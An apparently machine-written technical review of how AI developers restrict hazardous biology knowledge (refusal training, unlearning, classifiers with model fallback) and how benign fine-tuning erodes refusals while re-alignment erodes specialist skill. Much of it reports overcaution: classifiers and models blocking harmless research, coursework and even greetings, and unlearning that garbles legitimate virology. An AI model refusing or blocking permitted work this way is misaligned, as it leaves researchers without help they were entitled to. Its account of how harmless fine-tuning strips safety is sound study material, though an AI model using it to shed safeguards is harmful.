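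Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests. They can also use unlearning, which changes the weights so that the model no longer expresses the knowledge, or a classifier, a separate, smaller model that detects and blocks certain exchanges. Suppose one of these restrictions catches a vaccine researcher's harmless question about a virus:

| Restriction | What it changes | What the researcher gets | How a vetted researcher could still get help |
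|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | How the model responds | A refusal | A version trained to refuse less |
| Unlearning | The weights behind the knowledge | A wrong or garbled answer | The original model |
| Classifier | Nothing in the model | No answer, or one from a weaker model | The same model with a more permissive classifier |

### How unlearning scrambles hazardous text

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents 4,157 multiple-choice questions that experts wrote about biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need, without the most sensitive details. The paper also introduces an unlearning method, now called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which later studies such as *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) use.

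RMU changes the model's internal state at one layer, which is the list of numbers representing the text at that point. *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* gives the two parts of its training objective:

forget loss = ‖ a′ − c · u ‖², on hazardous text

retain loss = ‖ a′ − a ‖², on ordinary text.

Here a is the original model's state and a′ is the state of the model being trained. The vector u is a random direction, chosen once before training, and c is a large constant. Training minimizes the forget loss plus α times the retain loss, where α sets how strongly training preserves the original model's states on ordinary text.

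Suppose a state has only two numbers. A hazardous passage produces the state (2, 1), and the random target c · u is (6, 8). The forget loss is 4² + 7² = 65, and it falls to zero as training moves the state to the target. Because the target is unrelated to the passage, the later layers no longer have the information they need to answer. If the same training also shifts an ordinary passage from (3, 1) to (3, 2), the retain loss is 1. With α = 100, that shift adds 100 to the total loss, so further training is strongly pushed toward undoing it.

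For biology, the hazardous text was research papers that the benchmark's questions were based on, and the ordinary text came from Wikipedia. Li and colleagues also collected general biology papers to use as ordinary text, but unlearning worked better when the two sets were clearly different. As a result, the retain loss did little to protect harmless biology that resembled the hazardous papers.

### The damage to virology

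The scores below come from CUT, an earlier version of RMU. CUT used the difference between the model's states for prompts describing a novice and an expert, rather than a random target. RMU is simpler and performs similarly, according to a copy of the project's notes on Ecosyste.ms. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after unlearning both biology and cybersecurity. Guessing yields 25 percent.

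| Test | Zephyr 7B, before | Zephyr 7B, after | Yi 34B, before | Yi 34B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 65.5 | 29.3 | 76.3 | 30.9 |
| Virology | 52.4 | 22.9 | 56.6 | 27.7 |
| College biology | 65.3 | 64.6 | 88.2 | 81.9 |
| Hazardous chemistry | 44.2 | 40.5 | 54.4 | 50.2 |
| All MMLU subjects | 58.5 | 57.0 | 72.9 | 69.0 |

Zephyr and Yi both fell to about the level of guessing in virology, although Li and colleagues describe the lost knowledge as introductory. College biology scores barely changed in Zephyr but fell by 6.3 points in Yi. The researchers did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the safety benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

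Most of this damage doesn't show up in the overall MMLU score. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so if they all had the same number of questions, Zephyr's 29.5-point drop in virology would lower the average by only about 0.5 points. *ICCU* (2026) proposes a newer unlearning method and checks for collateral damage with a score pooled across all 57 subjects, so the check could easily miss the loss of an entire field.

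Li and colleagues found the same problem outside the sciences. When they made Zephyr unlearn law, its score on the targeted law questions fell from 56.7 to 22.9 percent, and its score in jurisprudence, which they wanted to keep, fell from 71.3 to 32.4 percent. Unlearning physics lowered the math score only from 34.6 to 33.5 percent. Math may be easier to separate from physics than jurisprudence is from law, but Zephyr's math score also had little room to fall.

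It is unclear whether unlearning removed the knowledge from the models. Linear probes on their internal states did only slightly better than guessing, which suggests that it did. But further training restored an unlearned Mistral 7B's score on hazardous cybersecurity questions. According to the paper's text, this training used ordinary computing material, but according to a figure caption, it used the hacking material. If ordinary material was enough, much of the knowledge must have survived in the weights, whereas hacking material could have taught it again.

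### Newer approaches to hazardous knowledge

Later researchers have tried to make unlearning more selective. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes RMU for disturbing internal states without regard to whether harmless knowledge uses the same features. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) offers a better way to look for damage, in which a language model picks technical terms out of the hazardous text and writes harmless questions about them, such as "What is cytomegalovirus (CMV)?" These questions test the knowledge most at risk, while most MMLU questions are unrelated to it.

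*Deep Ignorance* (2025) removes hazardous material from the pretraining data so that the model never learns it. The paper warns that the biology questions in WMDP measure factual knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack, and that a model can get some right by comparing the answer choices. A low WMDP score is therefore imperfect evidence of safety. A stable MMLU score also doesn't fully establish that harmless knowledge survived.

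*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a method that keeps hazardous knowledge in the model. The method trains the model on refusals and on hazardous answers labeled with a special mark. The paper reports that the model does not give the hazardous answers in use. It also reports fewer refusals of harmless questions on related topics than with ordinary refusal training. The marked model refused hazardous questions that the strongest unlearning method tested answered incorrectly. A refusal is better for a legitimate user, who can tell that the model has withheld an answer but might believe a wrong one.

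The paper also finds that refusals become more precise when a model retains more knowledge of the hazardous field. This makes sense, since telling a dangerous virology question from a harmless one requires some knowledge of virology. But the paper measures the loss of harmless knowledge as an average of biology, virology and non-STEM scores, which could again hide a large drop in virology.

### Refusals by the model itself

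Few studies have measured how often models refuse legitimate research questions. Zhang and colleagues found high refusal rates for health prompts on biological and chemical topics, but they had chosen prompts that many models refused, so these rates are weak evidence of how often models refuse ordinary laboratory questions.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. Those tests covered areas such as user wellbeing and Anthropic's usage policy, so they are weak evidence about research requests. For some biological risk tests, Anthropic used an earlier version of the model without refusal training because refusals would have lowered the scores. Those refusals were intended, since the tasks were deliberately hazardous, but they show that a biology score can understate a model's knowledge.

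### The biology classifier in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions. When the classifier detects a restricted topic in one of Anthropic's apps, a less capable Claude model answers instead, and the user sees a notice. The fallback model was Opus 4.8 at launch and later Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 states that the Messages API, which outside software uses to reach the model, had no automatic fallback by default.

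If dangerous questions are rare, most of the questions that even an accurate classifier blocks will be harmless. Suppose 100 out of a million biology questions are dangerous, and a classifier catches 99 of them while blocking 5 percent of the harmless ones. It would block 49,995 harmless questions, about 99.8 percent of everything it blocked. The developer might still consider this worthwhile if one missed question could contribute to a catastrophe, which is essentially how Anthropic defends its broad restrictions at launch.

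In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in its tests. The announcement does not give a false-positive rate, which cannbe calculated from the reduction alone. An 85 percent reduction would leave 13.5 percent of harmless biology questions blocked if the original classifier blocked 90 percent of them, or 6 percent if it blocked 40 percent.

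Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if it falls outside the classifier's intended scope, which includes virology, toxicology and molecular design. Blocking a legitimate vaccine researcher's question may therefore count as correct. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development." Fable 5.1, released in September, has the same biological safeguards.

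### What a fallback costs

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so giving both the same biology questions would isolate the cost of the safeguards. But Anthropic's life-science results cover Mythos 5.1, while its health results cover Fable 5.1. One can still estimate the cost by comparing Mythos 5.1 with Opus 5, the model that answers when Fable 5.1's classifier blocks a question:

| Test (%) | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5 | Difference |
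|---|---|---|---|
| Biological data problems that human experts solved | 90.3 | 91.4 | −1.1 |
| Biological data problems that they did not solve | 44.1 | 51.8 | −7.7 |
| Gene activity across a tissue | 77.6 | 72.5 | +5.1 |
| Gene activity in single cells | 61.9 | 60.6 | +1.3 |
| Predicting the effects of protein mutations | 49.3 | 47.7 | +1.6 |
| Designing protein sequences | 46.0 | 42.4 | +3.6 |
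| Ranking protein designs | 49.3 | 48.0 | +1.3 |
| Organic chemistry | 69.2 | 65.7 | +3.5 |
| Fixing laboratory protocols | 70.2 | 61.1 | +9.1 |
| Extending laboratory protocols | 77.2 | 80.0 | −2.8 |

Mythos 5.1 leads on seven of the ten tests, by an average of only 1.4 points across all of them. The cost to a Fable user also depends on how many questions the classifier blocks:

loss = share blocked × ( Mythos's score − Opus's score, on the blocked questions ).

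If the classifier blocked every question about fixing protocols and the fallback model answered them instead, Fable's score would fall by 9.1 points. If it blocked a fifth of them, and the difference between the models were the same on those, the score would fall by about 1.8 points. If that fifth got no answer at all, the score would fall by about 14 points. For API users, a missing fallback can therefore matter much more than the difference between the two models.

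Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 on eight of these ten tests, so biologists whom the earlier Fable 5 redirected to Opus 5 in August may have lost nothing on similar tasks. Users redirected in June got the older Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they may not represent the work its classifier blocks.

Independent researchers have had trouble checking such results. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test questions or sent them to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, a coding test, the rate of fallback to Opus 4.8 was 100 percent. An outside score for Fable 5 could therefore partly or entirely reflect Opus 4.8's performance.

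### What scientists say they lost

Mint's *Anthropic’s new fable AI model is met with user backlash over restrictions* quotes Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist and cancer researcher at the Jackson Laboratory, who said that Fable 5 refused everything he asked, even "hello." He suspected the model was reacting to biological topics in his chat history. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* reports that in July he posted a screenshot of the model apparently refusing to list the top unanswered questions in cancer research. Other users reported blocks on school-level topics, although one who asked about mitochondria got a basic answer with a warning.

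An anonymous biologist argues in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* that similar rules for every new model would block questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. The biologist worries more that Anthropic's warnings could lead to regulation that slows the discovery of new treatments.

These complaints predate the August update, which was meant to fix blocks on health and educational questions. They also come from people annoyed enough to speak publicly, so they do not show how many scientists the restrictions affected or how much work was lost.

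In an Anthropic exercise, five biologists, each paired with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. The pairs used a version of Mythos 5.1 without refusal training. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, and seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. No team used Opus 5, so the exercise does not measure how much help they would have lost by falling back to it.

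Anthropic now offers more permissive biology safeguards to vetted life scientists through its Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI has a similar arrangement for security workers. In 2024, Li and colleagues similarly proposed that the public use an unlearned model while approved virologists use the original.

### The evidence of danger

Anthropic bases its case for the restrictions largely on its own tests. It concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors." It treats both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons, though it acknowledges that this is hard to be certain about. It judges that neither model can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons.

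Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1's help with catastrophic scenarios a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it a 0. It scored 0.58 on a test of practical virology knowledge, compared with an average of 0.22 for human experts. It also made large numerical errors and reassured users about obstacles that turned out to be real, and people without the relevant expertise were less likely to notice these mistakes.

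Anthropic also says it has blocked researchers who may have been using Claude to develop biological weapons (Tom's Guide, *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*). Without knowing what the researchers intended, we cannot tell whether this prevented an attack or interrupted legitimate work.

The anonymous biologist objects that Anthropic has made strong claims about biological risk with little public evidence that its models are competent at biology. The virology score and expert ratings are some evidence of competence, but they give much weaker support for sending users to Opus 5, because that is safer only if Opus 5 would help an attacker less than Mythos 5 would. Mythos 5 outscored Opus 5 on the virology test, 0.59 to 0.55, but Opus 5 led on an older version, 0.59 to 0.56. The difference may be larger in long, multi-step projects, which Anthropic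 considers the main danger. To show this, the same experts would have to attempt the same projects with both models.

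## Why specialized models lose safety and what retraining them costs

When specialist training has weakened a model's safety, restoring it, or re-alignment, may undo part of what the specialist training taught.

In *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models*, Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used DPO on about 50,000 pairs of safe and unsafe answers to make TinyLlama, a chat model with 1.1 billion parameters, safer. They then fine-tuned all its weights on grade-school math problems. Finally, they applied RESTA, an existing repair method that adds a task vector for safety to the weights.

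| Stage | Math problems solved (%) | Safety score (CATQA) | Safety score (BeaverTails) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After safety training | 1.3 | 33.8 | 46.8 |
| After math training | 15.1 | 18.7 | 25.2 |
| After the repair | 2.9 | 37.3 | 49.6 |

For the safety scores, GPT-3.5 compared each answer with one from the model before its safety training. Some of the paper's scores are negative, so they are apparently wins minus losses.

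The math training cut both safety scores nearly in half, though math problems contain no harmful requests. RESTA then raised safety above its earlier level but erased 12.2 of the 13.8 points the model had gained in math. Because RESTA changes the weights by arithmetic instead of training, a model given further safety training could lose a different amount of its math gains.

### Why harmless data weakens refusal

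Ordinary fine-tuning minimizes only the loss on the new data. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) points out that the loss on the earlier safety examples often rises substantially during this training. Solved math problems contain no refusals, so training on them doesn't correct the rise, just as English-only training doesn't correct damage to a model's Swahili.

Fine-tuning on domain data also trains a model to comply, because every request in the data gets an answer. Suppose a model can either refuse a harmful request or comply, and it scores refusing 3 points higher. It would then refuse 95 percent of the time. If fine-tuning raises the score for complying by 4 points on every request, the refusal rate falls to 27 percent, even though the score for refusing hasn't changed.

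Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model extra safety training, then fine-tuned it on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. They then converted the model's internal state at each layer into token scores. On harmful requests, the score for refusal words still rose through the later layers, but the score for compliant words now rose higher.

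When the researchers made every answer begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry," the share of unsafe answers fell from 59.6 to 2.1 percent without any change to the weights. The model could evidently still write refusals, but this is weaker evidence that it still recognized harmful requests, because the phrase might make it refuse harmless ones too.

Guo and colleagues also copied the final layer's state from the safer model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9 percent of the lead that refusal words had held over compliant ones. They conclude that the final layer is the main cause of the failure, but the final state almost completely determines the next token, so copying it would restore most of the lead wherever in the network the damage occurred.

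How much safety the model lost depended heavily on the training method. These are the results for the standard Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, without the extra safety training:

| Fine-tuning on Alpaca | Unsafe answers (%) | MMLU exams (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 68.6 |
| All weights, 100 examples | 75.4 | 55.0 |
| All weights, 5,000 examples | 71.2 | 28.0 |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4 | 68.2 |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8 | 65.3 |

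Guo and colleagues argue that refusal is far more fragile than knowledge. The runs that changed all the weights are poor evidence for this because they also greatly lowered exam scores. The LoRA run with 5,000 examples supports the claim better, since unsafe answers rose by 38.6 points while the exam score fell by only 3.3.

### Results across random seeds and languages

Qi, Zeng and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2023 with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), Qi and Zeng's team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B Chat on two general datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, and both models then gave more harmful answers on average. The 2025 study set out to test whether those results were repeatable.

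Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on 14,624 examples from each of two datasets, one of them Dolly, using five random seeds. They then gave the models 440 harmful requests. Both models complied much more often after fine-tuning on either dataset, but the rate varied by seed. After four passes through Dolly, Llama complied with 73 to 82 percent of the requests. If compliance falls by nine points in a single run after a repair, the drop may therefore be due to the seed rather than the repair.

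The researchers also trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions. Compliance rose much less, and after one pass through the Dolly questions it was lower than before training. This suggests that unfamiliar text causes most of the safety loss. In the Norwegian and *CroCo* experiments, training on a model's own answers similarly preserved more of its existing skills.

These results are harder to interpret because the paper describes both starting models as instruction-tuned but links to the base versions. If Fraser and colleagues used the base versions, which had little safety training to lose, some of the increase came from teaching them to follow instructions.

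Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, looked at whether the language of the training data matters. They had Gemini write 1,000 harmless English examples and translate them into eight other languages, including Hindi, Irish and Tagalog. With each version they fine-tuned six instruction-tuned models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The table shows how often the three smallest models complied with harmful requests, before and after training in three of the languages:

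| Model | Training language | English requests (%) | Requests in the training language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2 / 65.5 | 30.2 / 65.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2 / 72.0 | 17.7 / 60.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | 30.2 / 76.8 | 16.6 / 42.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5 / 38.4 | 34.5 / 38.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5 / 49.5 | 13.2 / 25.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5 / 50.5 | 23.0 / 13.7 |
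| Qwen3 0.6B | English | 83.2 / 69.8 | 83.2 / 69.8 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2 / 72.5 | 65.7 / 43.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2 / 36.5 | 42.3 / 4.8 |

Gemma became much less safe in every case. Hindi training made Llama comply more often in English but less often in Hindi. Qwen seems to have become safer, but it also complied with fewer harmless requests, so it may simply have become a worse model.

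The larger models changed less, with some exceptions. After training in Portuguese, Gemma 3 4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. A developer who tested it only in English would probably have missed this, because training this model in other languages generally lowered its compliance with harmful requests in English.

Hawkins and colleagues used a strong LoRA setting. With a weaker setting, Gemma 3 1B's compliance with English requests rose from 30.2 percent to between 36.8 and 44.8 percent, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Changes in exam scores did not predict changes in safety.

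Training on harmless data can also cause over-refusal. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) reports one fine-tuned model that refused every harmful prompt but also refused 15.6 percent of safe prompts, up from 2.8 percent.

### Specialists that never learned to refuse

These experiments mostly used general instructions, and results for medical models are mixed. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* found that medical fine-tuning reduced safety in Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe but improved it in UltraMedical. In MedGemma, the effect depended on the model's size.

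A specialized model that rarely refuses harmful requests may never have learned to refuse them. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) describe the safety of a medical and a financial Llama 3 model as "eroded" by fine-tuning, but they also list both as base models. In one test, the medical model refused 16.8 percent of harmful requests and the financial model 23.4 percent. Both rates are above the 15.0 percent for an ordinary Llama 3.1 base model, so they give no evidence that specialization made the models less safe.

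How much retraining a model needs depends partly on whether it ever had safety training. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, ten safety examples were enough to reduce unsafe answers to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. A model that never had safety training would probably need many more.

The brief retraining also appeared to cause little loss of general ability in Llama models fine-tuned with LoRA, whose scores on three general benchmarks changed by between −0.1 and +2.0 points. But in one model with all its weights fine-tuned, it lowered the score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, by 10.6 points. These benchmarks do not measure specialist skill or show whether a model has started refusing too much. Excessive refusal is a real risk, since *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that adding too many safety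 examples to fine-tuning can make a model reject harmless queries.

### How safety training can undo specialist skill

General safety data may contain no cancer diagnoses or balance sheets, so safety training likewise leaves damage to those skills uncorrected.

Even brief training outside a field can reduce a model's performance in it. Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on science questions, which raised its score from 94.1 to 96.1 percent. Fine-tuning it on 100 examples from Alpaca, which is not a safety dataset, then lowered the score to 91.4 percent, below where it started.

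The two kinds of training can also pull the weights in conflicting directions, as training on two languages can. Zhao, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *The Forgotten Shield*, measure this overlap for medical models. If m is the change in weights from medical training and s is the task vector for safety, then adding s changes the amount of m in the model by

overlap = ( s · m ) / ‖m‖².

Suppose a model has only two weights, with m = (3, 1) and s = (−1, 1). The overlap is −2/10, so adding s reverses a fifth of the medical change. If s is (−1, 3) instead, the overlap is zero and the medical change stays intact. The model may still lose medical skill, because a change in any direction can affect its answers.

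### ORPO and DPO on medical and financial experts

*Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (Thakkar et al., 2024) measured how much skill two domain expert models lose in preference tuning. Both came from the base version of Llama 3 8B, one with further training in medicine and the other in finance. The researchers trained each on 7,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a general preference dataset, using LoRA with either DPO or ORPO. The skill scores below are averages over five tests per field, and the safety scores are the average share of safe answers across two tests.

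| Model | Medicine: skill | Medicine: safety | Finance: skill | Finance: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B base | 51.6 | 46.7 | 68.9 | 46.7 |
| Expert | 61.4 | 48.8 | 74.5 | 66.3 |
| Expert after ORPO | 59.8 | 63.6 | 74.1 | 66.7 |
| Expert after DPO | 59.5 | 54.1 | 70.4 | 51.8 |

ORPO made the medical expert about 15 percentage points safer but reduced its medical skill by 1.6 points, a sixth of what specialization had added. It hardly changed the financial expert. DPO removed about 4 of the 5.6 points the financial expert had gained from specialization and also made it less safe. One possible reason is that HH-RLHF rewards helpfulness as well as harmlessness.

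The separate tests suggest that the medical expert kept most of its factual knowledge, since its score on US medical licensing questions stayed at about 38 percent after DPO. But its score for judging whether two medical questions mean the same thing fell from 79.3 to 73.3 percent, and its score on questions about research abstracts fell from 68.9 to 62.2 percent. In finance, the largest drop was in answering a series of questions about company reports, from 74.4 to 65.9 percent.

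These costs depend on the training setup. The researchers tried two variations of ORPO on the medical expert and measured safety on BeaverTails alone:

| ORPO training | Medical skill | Safety (BeaverTails) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 67.8 |
| LoRA, HH-RLHF data | 59.8 | 81.5 |
| All weights, HH-RLHF data | 58.6 | 89.6 |
| LoRA, Safe-RLHF data | 60.3 | 86.1 |

Changing all the weights improved safety more than LoRA did, but it also reduced capability more. Switching to Safe-RLHF, a dataset with more informative answers to safe and unsafe prompts, improved both the safety and capability scores over the original LoRA run. The loss of 1.6 points can therefore be reduced, though differences this small could also be due to chance. Thakkar and colleagues use these runs as baselines for their own merging method, MergeAlign, so they had less reason to look for the best settings.

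Neither expert had any earlier safety training, so the experiment measures how much capability a model loses when it is first aligned. Re-alignment might cause a smaller loss if the model retains much of its earlier safety training.

### Domain skill before, after and after again

To measure the cost of re-alignment, researchers need to test domain skill before specialization, after it and after the safety training that follows. Thakkar and colleagues report scores for all three stages, but their starting model had no safety training. Yi and colleagues started from aligned models, but they repaired them with weight arithmetic. They covered five tasks, fine-tuning all the weights of TinyLlama and using LoRA on the seven-billion-parameter WizardLM. This table gives task scores before specialization, after it and after RESTA:

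| Task | TinyLlama, all weights | WizardLM, LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Math | 1.3 / 15.1 / 2.9 | 8.7 / 10.3 / 7.1 |
| Hindi | 32.2 / 39.9 / 33.2 | 35.9 / 40.1 / 39.2 |
| Chinese | 58.0 / 60.0 / 57.2 | 53.8 / 59.2 / 59.2 |
| English | 79.0 / 81.0 / 80.0 | 87.0 / 90.0 / 90.0 |
| Code | 7.9 / 11.0 / 11.6 | 1.2 / 12.8 / 12.8 |

In TinyLlama, the repair erased most of the gains in math and Hindi but none of the gain in code. The Hindi test offers three options, so a score of 33.2 is no better than guessing. In WizardLM, the repair caused little loss outside math. In math, it lowered the score below its starting point and did not make the model safer on CATQA.

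It is harder to tell what a repair has removed when a model is tested only before and after it. Zhao and colleagues applied RESTA to Lingshu-7B, a medical model that also reads images. Its safety score on a set of harmful requests rose from 47.5 to 99.8 percent, while its score on Chinese medical licensing questions fell from 75.1 to 32.1. Its score on US licensing questions fell less, from 63.5 to 58.5. The paper's tables give no exam scores for the general model Lingshu was built from, so the repair may have removed only what the medical training added, or it may also have damaged Chinese skills the general model already had. A model this cautious may also have refused some of the exam questions, in which case it retains part of the knowledge that appears lost.

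Yi and colleagues warn that ordinary safety training after specialization could make a model forget its specialist task, but they did not run that training. Giving the math version of TinyLlama a second round of DPO and retesting its math would directly measure any loss of math ability.

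## Methods that restore safety and keep the specialist skill

A team can make a specialized model safer without training it again. The team can change the weights by arithmetic, or leave them unchanged and steer the model while it answers. Either way, the team needs to know how much specialist skill the model keeps and whether it now refuses requests it should answer.

### RESTA: adding a safety vector

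RESTA erased most of TinyLlama's math gain in the tests by Yi and colleagues, but it did far less damage when its inventors tested it on a larger model. Bhardwaj, Anh and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, assume that fine-tuning changes the weights by

useful task change − λ · s,

where s is a safety vector and λ is how much of it the training undid. RESTA adds γ · s to the fine-tuned weights, which leaves a shortfall of (λ − γ) · s. If fine-tuning undid 0.6 of the vector and γ is 0.5, a sixth of the damage remains. Nobody knows λ in practice, so developers have to choose γ by testing. The researchers used 0.5 for every task.

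To get a safety vector, the researchers trained a copy of Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful questions with compliant answers, then subtracted the copy's weights from the original's. The resulting vector should mostly concern refusal. Subtracting a base model from its aligned version also gives a safety vector, but that vector includes what alignment taught the model about being helpful.

RESTA was tested on versions of Llama 2 fine-tuned for five tasks, using three sets of harmful questions that were not used to make the vector. After LoRA fine-tuning, the models gave harmful answers 18.6 percent of the time on average. RESTA lowered this to 6.2 percent, or to 5.1 percent when DARE was applied first. DARE here drops 30 percent of the fine-tuning changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. After fine-tuning of all the weights, RESTA lowered the rate from 9.2 to 1.5 percent, about the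 same as for the original Llama 2.

This table gives the task scores before fine-tuning, after it and after RESTA without DARE:

| Task | LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 61.4 / 65.0 / 64.2 | 61.4 / 65.8 / 65.8 |
| Hindi | 35.6 / 41.5 / 40.6 | 35.6 / 43.2 / 43.0 |
| English | 87.0 / 90.0 / 89.0 | 87.0 / 90.0 / 90.0 |
| Code | 11.6 / 15.9 / 14.6 | 11.6 / 18.3 / 17.7 |
| Math | 22.7 / 26.4 / 26.4 | 22.7 / 31.4 / 31.8 |

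RESTA removed about a fifth of the average gain from fine-tuning in the LoRA models and almost none in the others. The largest drop was in code and amounts to two of HumanEval's 164 problems.

TinyLlama may have lost more because it has less than a sixth as many parameters. The safety vectors may also have differed in strength. When Bhardwaj and colleagues varied γ in the Chinese model, its task score stayed close to the original until γ reached 1. A team should therefore try several values of γ on its own model instead of assuming that 0.5 is safe.

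RESTA worked less well outside English. The researchers wrote 550 harmful questions in English and translated them into Chinese and Vietnamese. LoRA models fine-tuned on Chinese or English instructions gave harmful answers to 34.6 percent of the English questions, and RESTA lowered this to 14.3 percent. On the Chinese questions, RESTA lowered the rate from 55.1 to 37.8 percent, still well above the original Llama 2's 15.3 percent. Even these results may overstate RESTA's effect, because the 100 questions used to create the safety vector came from the same set.

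Bhardwaj and colleagues did not measure how often the repaired models refused harmless requests, so some of the safety improvement could come from over-refusal, which their task tests would probably not reveal.

### MergeAlign: adding domain and alignment vectors

MergeAlign, the method proposed in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, doesn't need a deliberately unsafe copy. It works for an expert built from a base model that also has a general aligned version:

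θ_new = θ_base + ( θ_expert − θ_base ) + ( θ_aligned − θ_base ).

Suppose the base model has two weights, (0.50, 0.30). Medical training moves them to (0.58, 0.31), and alignment training separately moves them to (0.49, 0.36). The task vectors are therefore (0.08, 0.01) and (−0.01, 0.06), and adding both to the base weights gives merged weights of (0.57, 0.37). The first weight keeps most of its medical change, and the second keeps all of its alignment change. If alignment training had instead lowered the first weight to 0.43, its merged value would be 0.51, and nearly all of its medical change would be lost.

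This is the same sum that Huang and colleagues used to add a chat vector to a Chinese model. The researchers applied it to the medical and financial versions of Llama 3 8B that lost skill in preference tuning. They also tried SLERP on the expert and the aligned model, and used the same skill and safety tests as before:

| Model | Medicine: skill | Medicine: safety | Finance: skill | Finance: safety |
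|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 61.4 | 48.8 | 74.5 | 66.3 |
| General aligned model | 58.1 | 99.0 | 70.8 | 99.0 |
| MergeAlign | 61.3 | 99.0 | 74.1 | 98.8 |
| SLERP | 62.2 | 93.9 | 73.2 | 94.3 |

MergeAlign made both experts about as safe as the general model, with almost no loss in average skill. ORPO reduced the medical expert's skill more and improved its safety much less.

Merging lowered scores on two financial tests. The score for answering a series of questions about company reports fell from 74.4 to 67.6, nearly as low as after DPO, and the score for recognizing names fell from 63.6 to 58.2. These losses are hard to see in the financial average because a gain of 8.8 points in judging the tone of financial news made up for most of them. On both tests, the merged model scored between the expert and the general model, as would be expected if merging had moved it partway back toward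 a generalist.

The two safety tests also don't measure over-refusal. When asked how to make a walkway slippery, the medical expert model listed ways to do it, while the merged model warned that it was dangerous. The researchers count this as an improvement, and it probably is, but the tests wouldn't detect whether the merged model had also started withholding answers from doctors.

### Why merging failed in math

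The same researchers merged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with two other specialist models, one for coding and one for math. The coding model became safer with little effect on its programming, but the math model got worse at both math and safety. The researchers suggest that math depends on core reasoning abilities that are very sensitive to changes in the weights, so interpolation destroys them.

This explanation doesn't account for why adding an alignment vector would make a model less safe. RESTA also added a vector to Llama 2's weights without lowering its math score, so such changes do not always damage math ability. The amount of extra training may matter more than its subject. After a great deal of it, a model could be so far from its base that a vector computed from that base no longer has the intended effect, which could explain the loss of both safety and math skill. The researchers did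 not test this. They did find that dropping half of the changes at random before merging improved both math and safety compared with the plain merge, but it did not restore the model's math skill.

### Editing selected weights

Adding a whole vector changes many weights that may have nothing to do with safety. Subspace-oriented fusion, developed by Yi and colleagues, instead learns a mask that marks the parts of a task vector that matter for safety, and uses it when combining the task vector with the aligned model. IRR, also from 2024, identifies the fine-tuning changes that harm safety, removes them and recalibrates the rest. If fine-tuning changed two weights by (0.08, −0.03) and only the second change weakened refusal, IRR would remove that change, leaving (0.08, 0), and then adjust the 0.08 to compensate for what the removed change contributed to the task. Separating safety from skill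 in this way is difficult because one change can both weaken refusal and improve a diagnosis.

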